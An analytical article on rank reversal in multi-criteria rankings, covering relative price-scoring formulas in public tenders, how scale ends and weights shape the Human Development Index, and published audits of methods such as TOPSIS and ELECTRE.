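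The barrister Michael Bowsher worked through a tender with 60 points for price and 40 for quality, using the first formula. Bowsher (2015), in *Random effects of scoring price in a tender evaluation*, has four bids. Leaving out bid C, which doesn't affect who wins, gives this three-bid case:

| Bid | Price | Quality points | Total with D | Total without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 38 | 37.5 + 38 = 75.5 | 52.5 + 38 = 90.5 |
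| B | 350 | 32 | 42.9 + 32 = 74.9 | 60.0 + 32 = 92.0 |
| D | 250 | 15 | 60.0 + 15 = 75.0 | |

A wins if D takes part. If D withdraws, or the buyer disqualifies it, B wins.

A has six more quality points than B in both cases. B's advantage on price is 60 × lowest × (1/350 − 1/400), which is 5.4 points when D sets the lowest price and 7.5 when B does. The two bids tie when the lowest price is 280. Lunander (2009), in *En logisk fälla*, a report for Sweden's competition authority, calls this the shift price and derives it for several formulas. The buyer's announced weights of 60 and 40 don't alone determine whether six quality points outweigh an extra 50 in price, because that also depends on whether somebody bids below 280.

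A cheap losing bid can also have the opposite effect. Under the second formula, the gap in price points between two bids is their price difference divided by the lowest price, so it grows as the lowest price falls. Lunander gives an example with equal weights, in which a bid of 160 has a quality score of 4 and a bid of 190 has a score of 5. They tie when the lowest price is 150, and the bid of 160 is ahead when the lowest price is below that. Under the third formula, an extremely low or high bid favours quality because it widens the price range.

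Lunander recalculated several real tenders to see what would have changed their outcomes. In 2008 Sweden's Energy Markets Inspectorate received 11 bids for communications advice and scored price and quality relative to their ranges across the bids. The winning bid was 1,190 kronor with a quality grade of 52, while the bid with the highest grade, 53, was 1,450 kronor. If one of the losing bidders had asked for 8,300 kronor instead of 1,500, the bid with the highest grade would have won by 4.860 to 4.859. The buyer would then have paid 22 per cent more for one additional grade point.

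The quality grade of a losing bid can also change which bid wins. The Swedish Museum of Natural History bought career-planning services from a bidder that asked for 18,500 kronor and had a grade of 35. If one losing bid had received a grade of 19 instead of 32, another bid of 15,000 kronor with a grade of 32 would have won.

### Placing and removing bids

These formulas give companies a reason to enter bids they do not want to win. Under the first formula, a company can help a partner with an expensive, high-quality bid by entering a very cheap one of barely acceptable quality. But the cheap bid gets full marks for price, so its quality score must be low enough for it to lose. In Bowsher's example, a helper that bids 250 must score below 15.5 on quality, and one that bids 200 must score below 8. If the helper misjudges how the assessors will score its quality, it may win the contract at a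 price it did not want.

The third formula makes this strategy much safer, because a bid with an absurdly high price can change which other bid wins and is very unlikely to win itself. According to Lunander, the version that scores both price and quality by their ranges is far more open to strategic bidding than the first two formulas.

Removing a bid can be just as useful. B gains if D is excluded, even though D finishes behind the winner. Bowsher notes that B might argue that D's price is abnormally low or that D fails a quality threshold. Either argument may be sound, but B's motive for making it comes from the formula.

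An honest bidder also has to guess the lowest price, even if it knows its main rival's exact bid. In Lunander's example, price has a weight of 40 per cent, and a company is choosing between a bid of 150 with a quality score of 4 and a bid of 300 with a score of 5. Its main rival bids 200 with a score of 4.5. If the lowest price is 80, the company beats the rival only with the bid of 300, but if the lowest price is 100, it does so only with the bid of 150.

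Lunander conceded in 2009 that the danger could look theoretical without empirical evidence of collusion. The recalculated tenders show that the formulas can be manipulated, but they are not cases of actual manipulation.

Courts have ruled on a rank reversal that showed no sign of manipulation. Stilger and colleagues describe a Dutch municipality's tender that ranked supplier A first, B second and C third. The buyer rejected A after the first delivery because the product lacked a promised feature. It then applied the relative formula to the two remaining bids, and C came first. B sued and lost, and the appeal court in Arnhem also accepted the method because all the suppliers had known it. But the court criticised the buyer for not making clear whether it would recalculate the scores or take the runner-up if it excluded a supplier.

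### How often the winner changes

Stilger and colleagues tested the relative formulas on 315 real tenders with at least three bids. They removed one bid at a time and recalculated the ranking. They counted a reversal if removing a losing bid changed the winner, or if removing the winner put any bid other than the original runner-up in first place.

| Price formula | Reversal after removing the winner | Reversal after removing a losing bid |
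|---|---|---|
| Lowest price divided by own price | 1.90% | 0.07% |
| Distance from the lowest price | 1.59% | 0.00% |
| Distance from the highest price, over the range | 4.15% | 1.63% |
| Distance measured against the average price | 1.27% | 0.46% |
| Full points for every bid up to the average price | 5.43% | 5.41% |

They describe these figures as shares of tenders, but that cannot be right for the last column, because one tender in 315 would be 0.32 per cent. A rate of 0.07 per cent fits one reversal among roughly 1,500 losing bids. The chance that a tender contains at least one decisive losing bid may therefore be higher than the table suggests. Stilger and colleagues conclude that reversal is mostly a theoretical concern, partly because bidders rarely withdraw after the buyer announces the ranking.

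That conclusion covers only the effect of removing bids. In *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022) also studied the effect of adding one. For 211 Dutch tenders that had used one of the first two formulas, they calculated whether a fictional losing bid could change the winner. It could in 28 of them, or 13 per cent. In 75 of the tenders, reversal was impossible because the winner was best on both price and quality. Among the other 136, the rate was 21 per cent.

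Adding a fictional losing bid could change the winner in 19 per cent of tenders without a minimum quality threshold and 8 per cent of those with one. With a threshold, fewer bids can be cheap enough to change the price scores and still lose on quality. The percentages overstate how often a real extra bidder would change the result, because the fictional bids were on average 42 per cent cheaper than the lowest real bid.

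Lunander studied 90 Swedish tenders. In those where reducing the lowest price could have changed the winning bid's ranking, the reduction had to be about 50 per cent on average. In some tenders 5 to 10 per cent would have been enough, while others needed more than 90 per cent.

Schotanus and colleagues also removed the cheapest bid from each tender, which caused a reversal in about one case in 40. They say this confirms the earlier Dutch results, but the range they cite, 1.27 to 6.35 per cent, comes from removing winning bids. Their simulations better indicate when reversals are likely. With the first formula, no quality threshold and a price weight of 40 to 60 per cent, the average reversal rate rose from 2.1 per cent with three bids to 4.8 per cent with eight. The rate fell almost to zero when the standard deviation of prices was 5 per cent instead of 20, and more than doubled when it was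 30 per cent.

### Scoring prices without the other bids

Absolute scoring prevents these reversals. The buyer can replace the highest and lowest prices in the third formula with fixed bounds, or deduct a set amount from each bid's price for every quality point and award the contract to the bid with the lowest adjusted price.

In Bowsher's example, A costs 50 more than B and has six more quality points, so the extra quality costs 8.33 per point. If the buyer values a point at 10, the adjusted prices are 20 for A, 30 for B and 100 for D, and A wins. If the buyer values a point at 8, the adjusted prices are 96, 94 and 130, and B wins. Bidders can work out before they bid whether an improvement in quality is worth its cost.

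In return, absolute scoring requires the buyer to know something about the market. Ten of the 14 absolute formulas that Stilger and colleagues examined need an extra input, such as a reference price or a price range, which the buyer may set badly. Schotanus and colleagues expect absolute scoring to bring better bids as well, and they cite two earlier studies in support, but they say research is still needed on when it does so.

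Ho Chen's *An economic approach to public procurement* (2008) gives a relative formula that avoids reversal without any market estimate. It deducts half the maximum price points for each doubling of the price relative to the lowest bid. A change in the lowest price shifts every bid's score by the same number of points, so the difference between two scores stays the same. B's advantage over A on price is 60 × 0.5 × log₂(400/350), or 5.8 points, so A stays ahead with or without D. The third option cancels out because the formula compares price ratios, as it does with the weighted geometric mean in AHP. The buyer must accept that a given percentage difference in price is always worth the same number of points.

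### What laws and official guidance require

Portugal prohibits relative scoring in public procurement, according to Schotanus and colleagues. The ban may change. Chambers' *Public Procurement 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that the government proposed extensive amendments to the Public Contracts Code in April 2026 and that approval was likely in the second half of the year.

Sweden has discouraged relative scoring without banning it. In 2005 the government's procurement board advised buyers against it because of "dumping effects", the influence of artificially low bids. Lunander reports that the courts had nevertheless accepted both relative scoring and the pricing of quality by 2009. Critics had objected that relative scoring lacked transparency and that pricing quality stated weights in money instead of percentages.

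Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court has since restricted one form of absolute scoring. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a buyer may not give different prices the same points, as preset price bands do, because suppliers would then have less reason to offer their lowest price. A fixed scale that gives full points to every price below some floor seems open to the same objection.

Denmark permits formulas that depend on the bids. In *Evalueringsmodeller* (2022), its competition authority, Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, requires the buyer to state "unambiguously" in advance how the formula depends on the bids, and to leave itself no choice after opening them. This stops the buyer from steering the result, but another bidder still can. The authority cautions buyers that bids far from the rest can affect the outcome. In Norway, Ostgard's *Evalueringsmodeller* (2022), a presentation on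 the state's procurement site, lists "known drawbacks" of converting prices to points, but no known methodological or legal problems with putting a monetary value on quality.

South Africa, by contrast, requires a relative price formula when buyers award contracts on several criteria. In a South African trade magazine in 2021, Maswime objected that a new lowest bid forces the buyer to rescore all the others, even though those offers have not changed. He questioned how this fits the constitutional duty to buy cost-effectively.

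Buyers have practical reasons for keeping relative formulas. They often do not know the lowest achievable price before the tender, and Stilger and colleagues accept the best bid received as a reasonable approximation of it, but see a much weaker case for using the highest or average price. The formulas are also familiar and easy to explain to managers and suppliers. In the experience of Schotanus and colleagues, many buyers believe that reversal will not happen in their own tender. HIS, the purchasing office for six Dutch ministries, supplied 252 of the 303 tenders in their dataset. After seeing the results, it stopped using relative scoring except in special cases.

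## The Human Development Index under moving scale ends and changed weights

A buyer who fixes price bounds has to decide where to set them and when to revise them. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faces the same decision with the Human Development Index (HDI), which it has used since 1990 to rank countries by health, education and income. UNDP has switched between observed and fixed scale ends three times. Readers of the index pay attention to very small differences. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the global value rose by 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress since the index began, apart from the pandemic years.

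The current index uses four indicators. Life expectancy at birth measures health. Two indicators measure education: the years of schooling a child starting school can expect and the average years adults have completed. The fourth is gross national income per head, adjusted for price differences between countries. UNDP rescales each indicator with the range-normalisation formula and averages the two education results. Before rescaling income, it takes the logarithm of the value and of both scale ends, so a 10 per cent rise counts equally in a rich country and a poor one.

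This gives each country one score for each of the three dimensions. Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

### Observed ends, fixed ends and the reasons for each

| Indicator | Fixed in 1994 | Observed, 2010 | Fixed in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, years | 25 to 85 | 20 to 83.2 | 20 to 85 |
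| Mean years of schooling | 0 to 15 | 0 to 13.2 | 0 to 15 |
| Expected years of schooling | not used | 0 to 20.6 | 0 to 18 |
| Income per head | $200 to $40,000 | $163 to $108,211 | $100 to $75,000 |

The Human Development Index originally set its scale ends at the highest and lowest values observed among countries, so a country's score could fall while its own figures improved. Suppose the lowest life expectancy is 40 years. If one country improves from 60 to 61 years while the country with the highest life expectancy improves from 78 to 80, the first country's life expectancy score falls from 0.526 to 0.525. UNDP's *Technical notes* (1994) replaced the observed ends with fixed ones, which prevents this.

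The fixed income maximum also served as a cap, so any income above $40,000 counted as $40,000. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) attributes its removal in 2010 to countries bunching at the top. No country had exceeded the cap when UNDP introduced it, but by 2007, 13 did, and they all received the same income score. UNDP also wanted the dimension scores to vary over similar ranges, which would make their implicit weights more equal.

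Each of the new maxima came from a single country in a single year. Zavaleta and Tomkinson's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2011), the first version of the same guide, traces them to Japan in 2010 for life expectancy, the United States in 2000 and Australia in 2002 for schooling, and the United Arab Emirates in 1980 for income. The income minimum was Zimbabwe's in 2008. A year later, UNDP lowered that minimum to $100 because the geometric mean breaks down near zero. A country at the minimum scores zero for income, which makes its whole HDI zero even if its people are healthy and educated.

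In 2014 UNDP returned to fixed maxima, because observed maxima could change every year and it had struggled to convince users not to compare values from different reports. It called the new maxima "aspirational goals". According to UNDP's *Technical notes* (2014), the schooling maxima were 18 years, which corresponds to a master's degree in most countries, and 15 years, the highest average for adults projected for 2025. The income maximum of $75,000 a year rested on a study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which UNDP took to show virtually no gain in well-being above that amount. In the *Human Development Report 2014* (2014), UNDP said it hoped to keep the new maxima for at least five years.

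UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) keeps the scale ends set in 2014. Life expectancy has since passed the upper end of 85 years in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino. Nine countries exceeded the income cap in 2023, whereas in 2014 UNDP expected only three to exceed it within five years. This is partly because incomes have grown, but UNDP has also switched from 2011 dollars to 2021 dollars while keeping the income ends at $100 and $75,000. Because a dollar bought less in 2021, both ends are now lower in real terms.

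UNDP made a similar change to its country groups in 2014. Before then, it divided the ranking into quarters, so whenever one country moved up a group, another had to move down. It now uses fixed boundaries, with "very high human development" starting at an HDI of 0.800.

### A moving maximum under the arithmetic mean

Georgia and Panama are close neighbours in the 2025 ranking. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) gives Georgia an HDI of 0.844 and Panama 0.839, based on these data for 2023:

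| | Life expectancy | Expected schooling | Mean schooling | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 74.5 | 16.8 | 12.7 | $20,753 |
| Panama | 79.6 | 13.3 | 10.8 | $34,385 |

Georgia leads Panama by 0.161 on the education score and trails by 0.078 on health. The income gap depends on the maximum income used to set the scale. If the richest country on record had an income of $40,000, Panama would lead by 0.084 on income. If a country with an income of $75,000 then joined the list, Panama's lead would shrink to 0.076, even though neither country's income had changed. Under the arithmetic mean, this would move Georgia ahead of Panama, because Panama's combined lead on health and income would fall from 0.162, slightly more than Georgia's 0.161 lead on education, to 0.154.

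| Income maximum | Arithmetic mean: Georgia | Arithmetic mean: Panama | Geometric mean: Georgia | Geometric mean: Panama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| $75,000 | 0.845 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| $108,211 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.824 |

The two countries change order when the income maximum is about $46,900, though the exact point is uncertain because the published data are rounded. As with the delivery routes, a third option widens one scale and reduces that objective's effective weight; here, adding a very rich country reduces the weight of income, which helps the poorer of the other two.

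A 2003 Colombian report added a homicide score to the HDI and took the simple average of the four dimensions. For international comparisons, the scale ran from 0 to 85 homicides per 100,000 people. For comparisons between Colombian regions, the report lowered the maximum to 20 to show the differences more clearly. On a linear scale, a gap of ten homicides per 100,000 then changes the total by 0.125 instead of 0.029. Homicide had a stated weight of one quarter in both versions, but its effective weight was more than four times as large in the second.

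### Why the geometric mean removes the effect, and where it does not

Under the geometric mean, Georgia leads in every row of the table, and always by the same ratio. Write m for the minimum and M for the maximum of one dimension. Replacing M with M′ multiplies every country's score on that dimension by

(M − m) / (M′ − m).

On the logarithmic income scale, raising the maximum from $40,000 to $75,000 multiplies every country's income index by 0.905. If the HDI is a sum of its three indices, this changes the balance between them because only the income term shrinks. If it is their geometric mean, every country's HDI is multiplied by the cube root of 0.905, or 0.967, so no two countries can change places.

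UNDP adopted the geometric mean because it penalizes uneven performance; the protection against moving maxima was a side effect. In UNDP's example, a country that scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 0.5 on all three dimensions, but its geometric mean is only 0.36.

Changing a maximum can alter the ranking in the current index, although UNDP's guide concludes that it will not. The guide's conclusion holds for a dimension with a single indicator and no cap, but the current index caps scores at 1 and uses two indicators for education. When a maximum falls, a country already above it still scores 1, while the scores of poorer countries rise. In education, UNDP has used the arithmetic mean of the two indicators since 2014, so changing either schooling maximum alters the balance between them.

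UNDP acknowledges that minima are a more general problem. Changing a minimum changes the ratio between two countries' scores, so its effect does not cancel out when the countries are compared. UNDP therefore chose minima that it regards as natural zeros. It set the minimum for life expectancy at 20 years, reasoning that a society whose members typically died before reproductive age would die out.

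Kuwait and Antigua and Barbuda, which have published values of 0.852 and 0.851, illustrate each of these effects. Kuwait is much richer, with an income of $56,612 against $27,387, but its adults average 7.6 years of schooling against 11.6. These HDI values are calculated from the rounded data:

| Scale ends | Kuwait | Antigua and Barbuda |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the 2025 notes | 0.852 | 0.850 |
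| Income maximum lowered to $40,000, with a cap | 0.864 | 0.879 |
| Schooling maxima of 2010 (20.6 and 13.2 years) | 0.843 | 0.849 |
| Income minimum lowered to $50 | 0.853 | 0.855 |

The case in the last row could occur in practice. UNDP says in its *Human Development Index Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) that it will change the income minimum if any country's income falls close to $100 or below it. The collapse of one very poor economy could then reverse the order of Kuwait and Antigua and Barbuda. The switch to 2021 dollars had a similar but milder effect because it lowered the real value of the minimum.

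Changing the life expectancy minimum can also reverse a ranking. Saint Kitts and Nevis ranks one place above Panama, with 0.840 to 0.839. With the pre-2010 minimum of 25 years and everything else unchanged, Panama would lead by about 0.837 to 0.833.

### The smallest change of weights that reverses two options

A change in a scale end acts like a change in a weight, so it helps to know how large a change of weight two options can withstand. Take routes A and B from the worked example, with range normalisation. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety. A leads by d1 on the normalised speed score, and B leads by d2 on safety. A has the higher total when w · d1 is greater than (1 − w) · d2, which means when w exceeds

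w* = d2 / (d1 + d2).

Among A, B and C, d1 is 0.375 and d2 is 0.5, so A overtakes B when the weight on speed rises above 0.57. With D included, d1 is 0.353 and d2 is 0.25, and the threshold falls to 0.41. Equal weights put 0.5 on speed, which is between the two thresholds, so adding D moves A ahead of B.

Adding D has exactly the same effect on the order of A, B and C as leaving D out and raising the weight on speed from 0.50 to 0.65. A planner who would debate that change in weight at length might not notice the same effect when it comes from an extra row in the table.

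Bowsher's tender works the same way. The buyer had announced a price weight of 60 per cent. Bid B needs a price weight above 62.7 per cent to beat A when the cheap losing bid D is included, but 54.5 per cent is enough when D is left out, so removing D moves B ahead of A.

With three or more objectives, there are many ways to change the weights. Let d_i be the leader's advantage over its rival on objective i (negative where it is behind), and let g be its lead in the weighted total. Moving an amount of weight t from objective i to objective j changes the lead by t · (d_j − d_i). The quickest way to remove the lead is to take weight from the objective with the leader's largest advantage and give it to the one with its largest disadvantage. The smallest amount of weight that has to move is therefore

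t = g / (largest d − smallest d),

provided that the first objective has that much weight to lose. The same calculation applies when the objectives are rewards in the training of a language model.

In Belton and Gear's AHP example, B leads A by 0.019 before an option is copied, and the differences between their scores on individual criteria range from −0.727 to 0.727. Moving 1.3 percentage points of weight from the first criterion to the second erases that lead, so the order was fragile even without the copy.

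The HDI multiplies three scores, each raised to a power that acts as its weight, currently one third. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a weighted sum, so the formula still applies if d_i is the difference between the logarithms of two countries' scores. On this measure, Georgia leads Panama by 0.199 on education but trails by 0.089 on health and 0.090 on income. With equal weights, Georgia's total lead is 0.0064. Dividing this by 0.199 + 0.090 gives a critical shift of 0.022. If UNDP gave education 31.1 per cent and income 35.5 per cent instead of 33.3 each, the two countries would tie, and any further shift from education to income would put Panama ahead.

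### How far the ranking depends on the weights

The countries ranked 51st to 62nd in the 2025 table provide a wider test, and a demanding one, because their HDI values all lie between 0.833 and 0.853. The next table ranks these twelve against each other, first with equal weights and then with one dimension raised to 40 per cent and the other two lowered to 30. An equals sign marks a tie in the published values.

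| Country | Equal weights | Health 40% | Education 40% | Income 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Kuwait | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Seychelles | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Bulgaria | 5= | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Romania | 5= | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Georgia | 7 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 8 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Panama | 9 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Brunei Darussalam | 10= | 10 | 12 | 3 |
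| Kazakhstan | 10= | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Costa Rica | 12 | 9 | 11 | 12 |

Countries with uneven scores change rank the most when the weights change. Brunei Darussalam has the maximum income score but only 0.69 for education, and its rank varies from third place to last place. Antigua and Barbuda, with scores between 0.82 and 0.89, moves by two places at most. Unless a country's scores are fairly even, its rank in this part of the table therefore depends as much on the weights as on the country's scores.

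No choice of weights can reverse the order of two countries if one scores at least as high as the other on all three dimensions. Only two of the 66 pairs in the group meet this condition. Seychelles scores higher than Saint Kitts and Nevis on all three, and Bulgaria scores higher than Kazakhstan, though Bulgaria's education lead is small enough for rounding to matter. The order of each of the other 64 pairs depends on the weights.

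These figures would make the whole ranking look much less reliable than it is. Benin, with a life expectancy of 60.8 years, 3.2 years of adult schooling and an income of $3,806, is behind all twelve countries on every indicator, so no choice of weights could lift it above any of them. Most comparisons between countries far apart in the ranking are safe, either because one is behind on every indicator or because the gap is so large. The disputes are over countries close together in the ranking, whose order people wouldn't already know without it.

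### Reporting the share of weightings

An analyst can test the full range of possible weights instead of defending one set, and report how often each option comes first. Decision analysts call one family of such methods stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. In its simplest form, a computer draws many sets of weights at random, with every combination that adds up to 1 equally likely. It ranks the options under each set and reports the share of draws in which each option takes first place, second place and so on.

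With two options and two objectives, the share of weightings that puts each option first can be calculated by hand. Among routes A, B and C, A comes first when the weight on speed is above 0.57, which is 43 per cent of all weightings. B comes first in the other 57 per cent, and C never comes first.

The possible weights form a triangle with health, education and income at its corners. Georgia ranks above Panama in the part nearest the education corner, where education has a weight above roughly 31 per cent. This part covers about 47 per cent of the triangle, so Panama ranks higher under slightly more than half of all weightings, even though Georgia ranks higher in the official index. This does not make the official order wrong, but it shows that the order depends on the choice of weights.

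A weakness of the shares is that they treat all weightings as equally likely, which is itself a judgment. Its effect depends on how the analyst divides up the objectives. With three dimensions, each gets one third of the weight on average. If the analyst treated the two schooling indicators as separate objectives, each of the four would average one quarter, and education would get half. This would change the answer even though no one had claimed that education had become more important.

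The shares also depend on the option set. Adding D to the delivery routes lowers the threshold to 0.41 and raises A's share of first places from 43 to 59 per cent. The method covers every weight but still takes its scale from the current options.

Ranges of weights can be more useful than shares when people partly agree on the weights. If a panel decided that education deserves at least a third of the weight, Georgia would rank ahead of Panama however the rest was split between health and income, so the panel's members would not need to agree on that split.

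### Equal weights, negotiated weights and the value of a rank

UNDP defends the HDI's equal weights with a value judgment, the assumption that all human beings value the three dimensions equally. It also cites Noorbakhsh (1998) and Decancq and Lugo (2009) as statistical support. Statistics can show whether other weights would change the results much, but they cannot establish what people value. The better argument for equal weights is the practical one that everybody can understand them and no government can suspect UNDP of choosing them to favour a rival.

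As in AHP, though, "equal" has no fixed meaning without the scale ends. Under the geometric mean, a 1 per cent fall in any dimension score has the same effect on the HDI. That sounds neutral, but it implies a rate of exchange between years of life and income. For a small change, one year of life expectancy offsets an income per head of

income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20).

This comes to about $2,030 in Georgia and $340 in Benin. The maxima drop out of the formula, as they should, but both minima remain. If the minimum for life expectancy were still 25 years, a year of life in Georgia would offset about $2,240.

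Weights can also be justified by negotiation, in which the people who will use the ranking, or live with its consequences, settle the value judgment openly. UNDP encourages this for national versions of the index, advising each country to set its own weights, minima and maxima according to its priorities, and to justify the scale ends it chooses. However, two countries with different national indices can no longer use them to compare themselves, and a government could negotiate the weights that suit it.

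UNDP publishes the HDI to three decimal places and gives countries with the same published value the same rank, because its tests found that for most countries differences in the fourth decimal are not statistically significant. This rounding addresses errors in the data but not the effect of changing the weights. Georgia and Panama differ by 0.005, five times the smallest published difference, yet a shift of 2.2 percentage points in the weights removes the gap.

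Giving each country a range of ranks would better show what the index can support. Kuwait, for example, would have a range of first to eighth in its group of twelve under the weights tried here. The broad categories are much more stable than the ranks within them. All twelve countries stay above the 0.800 boundary for very high human development under each of the three alternative weightings. The lowest value is 0.822, for Brunei Darussalam when education counts for 40 per cent.

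## An audit of published ranking methods

Decision analysts have published dozens of ranking methods besides AHP, the tender formulas and the HDI, and many of these also compute their scales from the current option set. Researchers have therefore devised general tests that work on any of these methods, and have recently run them on the examples that the inventors used to introduce their methods.

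### TOPSIS step by step

TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, dates from 1981. *Chapter 7 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025), a textbook chapter, lists applications in supply chains, engineering, business and health. The idea is that a good option lies close to the best scores in the set and far from the worst ones. If higher scores are better on every criterion, the steps are:

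1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of all the options' squared scores on that criterion.
2. Multiply the result by the criterion's weight.
3. Take the highest weighted score on each criterion as the best point, and the lowest as the worst point. Usually no single option sits at either.
4. Measure each option's straight-line distance from both points, by squaring the gap on each criterion, adding the squares and taking the root.
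5. Divide the distance from the worst point by the sum of the two distances. This gives a closeness between 0 and 1, and the highest closeness ranks first.

In TOPSIS, the option set affects the first step, where every option adds to the divisor, and the third, where the extreme scores set the best and worst points. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) traces rank reversal to these two steps. Fixing only one of them means the other can still cause reversals.

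The delivery routes show the effect if speed is weighted 0.4 and safety 0.6. As before, A scores (90, 60), B (60, 80) and C (10, 40), and the dominated route D scores (5, 0).

| Route | Distance from worst, without D | Closeness, without D | Distance from worst, with D | Closeness, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.315 | 0.739 | 0.458 | 0.804 |
| B | 0.289 | 0.723 | 0.489 | 0.816 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.377 |
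| D | | | 0 | 0 |

Adding D puts B ahead of A. D's scores are so low that the divisors hardly change, and A and B stay about 0.11 from the best point. But the worst point's safety score drops from 40 to 0, so both routes are now 40 points further above it. Because TOPSIS squares the gaps, those 40 points add more to the distance of B, which was already further from the worst point on safety.

With range normalisation and a weighted sum, D has the opposite effect. Under the same weights, adding D cuts B's lead over A from 0.150 to 0.009. An analyst therefore needs to know the method to predict which route a bad option will help.

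### Three tests for a ranking method

Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, apply three tests that Triantaphyllou had set out a few years earlier:

- Worsening: replace an option that is not the best with a worse one. The best option should stay the best.
- Cycles: run the method on every pair of options separately. If x beats y and y beats z, then x should beat z.
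- Rebuilding: combine the pairwise results into one ranking. It should match the ranking of the full set.

TOPSIS fails two of these on routes A, B and C. If C's safety score falls from 40 to 35, A stays ahead of B by 0.743 to 0.740, but if it falls to 30, B leads by 0.755 to 0.748. When the routes are compared in pairs, A and B each beat C, and B beats A by 0.520 to 0.480. These results contain no cycle, but they give the order B, A, C, whereas ranking all three together gives A, B, C.

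Wang and Triantaphyllou tested ELECTRE II and III, part of a family of methods that Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. ELECTRE compares options in pairs. It checks whether enough criteria, by weight, support the claim that one option is at least as good as the other, and whether that option is too far behind on any single criterion. It then builds a ranking from these comparisons. In a published case about where to put a wastewater plant in Ireland, ELECTRE II ranked site 2 first of five. When Wang and Triantaphyllou lowered site 3's score by one point on each of the seven criteria, site 5 tied with site 2.

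They tested ten real cases from the literature. Six failed the worsening test. Nine failed the cycle test, and the tenth had no cycles but failed the rebuilding test. They caution that passing the worsening test does not prove a case immune, because their program randomly chose which option to worsen and by how much.

### What the audit found

Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, turned the three tests into open-source software and ran it on 27 combinations of method and data, drawn from 20 published methods, including TOPSIS. They reproduced each inventor's worked example, including the normalisation, and where a paper left a step unclear, they inferred it from the published results.

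| Test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening | 26 (96.3%) | 1 (3.7%) |
| Cycles | 23 (85.2%) | 4 (14.8%) |
| Rebuilding | 14 (51.9%) | 13 (48.1%) |

The four examples with cycles came mostly from methods that measure an option's distance from a boundary or reference region computed from the whole set. These four also fail the rebuilding test, because pairwise results that form a cycle cannot be combined into a single ranking. In the other nine failures, the pairwise results were consistent with each other but disagreed with the full ranking, as with the three routes. Cabral and colleagues attribute these nine to normalisation constants and reference points that change when a method is applied to two options instead of the whole set.

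These inventors chose their examples to show their methods at work, so nobody can dismiss the failures as artificial. But 27 examples are few, and the methods include SPOTIS, which was designed to resist rank reversal, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often reversals happen in practice.

The high pass rate for worsening also depends on how the software worsens an option. On each criterion, it lowers the option's score by a random amount between zero and the gap between that score and the score of the option ranked just below. For the lowest-ranked option, the upper limit is the median of the gaps higher up the ranking. The software also stops any score from crossing zero.

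On the routes, this procedure could lower C's speed by at most 10 km/h and its safety by at most 30 points. That is enough to put B ahead of A in most draws, so the test can catch a real weakness. But the limits come from the gaps between neighbouring options, so they exclude outliers that stretch a range several times over, such as the 8,300-kronor bid that would have changed the winner of the Swedish communications tender. The 96.3 per cent is therefore little evidence of what an extreme new option would do.

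Cabral and colleagues say that a worsened option always stays between its two neighbours in the ranking, but their formula does not guarantee this. For example, an option scoring (9, 3) that ranks just above one scoring (5, 5) could fall to (5, 1), and the option scoring (5, 5) would then dominate it.

Cabral and colleagues also use a narrower standard in their audit than Wang and Triantaphyllou did, who wanted the unchanged options below the winner to keep their order too. The audit checks only whether the winner stays first.

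The rebuilding test, by contrast, overstates everyday risk, because cutting a set of ten options down to two changes the scale far more than adding or removing one option does. With range normalisation, cutting to two options also discards the size of every difference between them. A method can therefore fail this test on data where no single addition or removal would reverse the order of the other options. Neither figure measures how often adding or removing one option changes the order of the rest, which is what a user is most likely to want to know.

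### A cycle among cryptocurrencies

Cabral and colleagues also examined in detail a TOPSIS ranking of nine cryptocurrencies on six criteria, which measure average returns and several kinds of variability over 7-day and 15-day windows. Bitcoin stayed first under every worsening. The next three currencies formed a cycle, in which BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ether and Ether beat BNB. An investor who wanted only the top currency could ignore the cycle, but the pairwise results don't determine which currency comes second.

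Because the same cycle appeared with both windows, they suggest it is a structural property of the method on these options. The evidence for this is thin because both windows use the same price history and are not independent checks. The procedure also calculates the criteria weights from the data, giving more weight to criteria on which the options differ more. It therefore sets new weights for every pair, and the cycle may come from the changing weights rather than the distances in TOPSIS.

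### An option worse than all the others

Edalatpanah added and removed whole options in trials with eight invented suppliers, which is closer to the everyday question. Adding a dominated ninth supplier reversed the order of three pairs of suppliers, and Supplier 3 dropped from second place to fourth. The addition widened the range of scores on every criterion, but by different amounts, so the effective weight of the second criterion fell by 20 per cent while those of the other four fell by 9 to 12 per cent.

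Supplier 2 ranked first before and after, and in every trial that included it, so a test that checks only the winner would find no rank reversal in this data set. But a buyer who needed a backup supplier would now choose supplier 5 over supplier 3 because of a bidder that nobody would hire.

Five of the deletions moved an end of a scale without reversing any pair. Whether a deletion reversed a pair did not depend only on how much it changed a range. Deleting supplier 3 shrank one range by 21 per cent and reversed no pairs, while deleting supplier 4 shrank two ranges by only 8 and 6 per cent and reversed two pairs.

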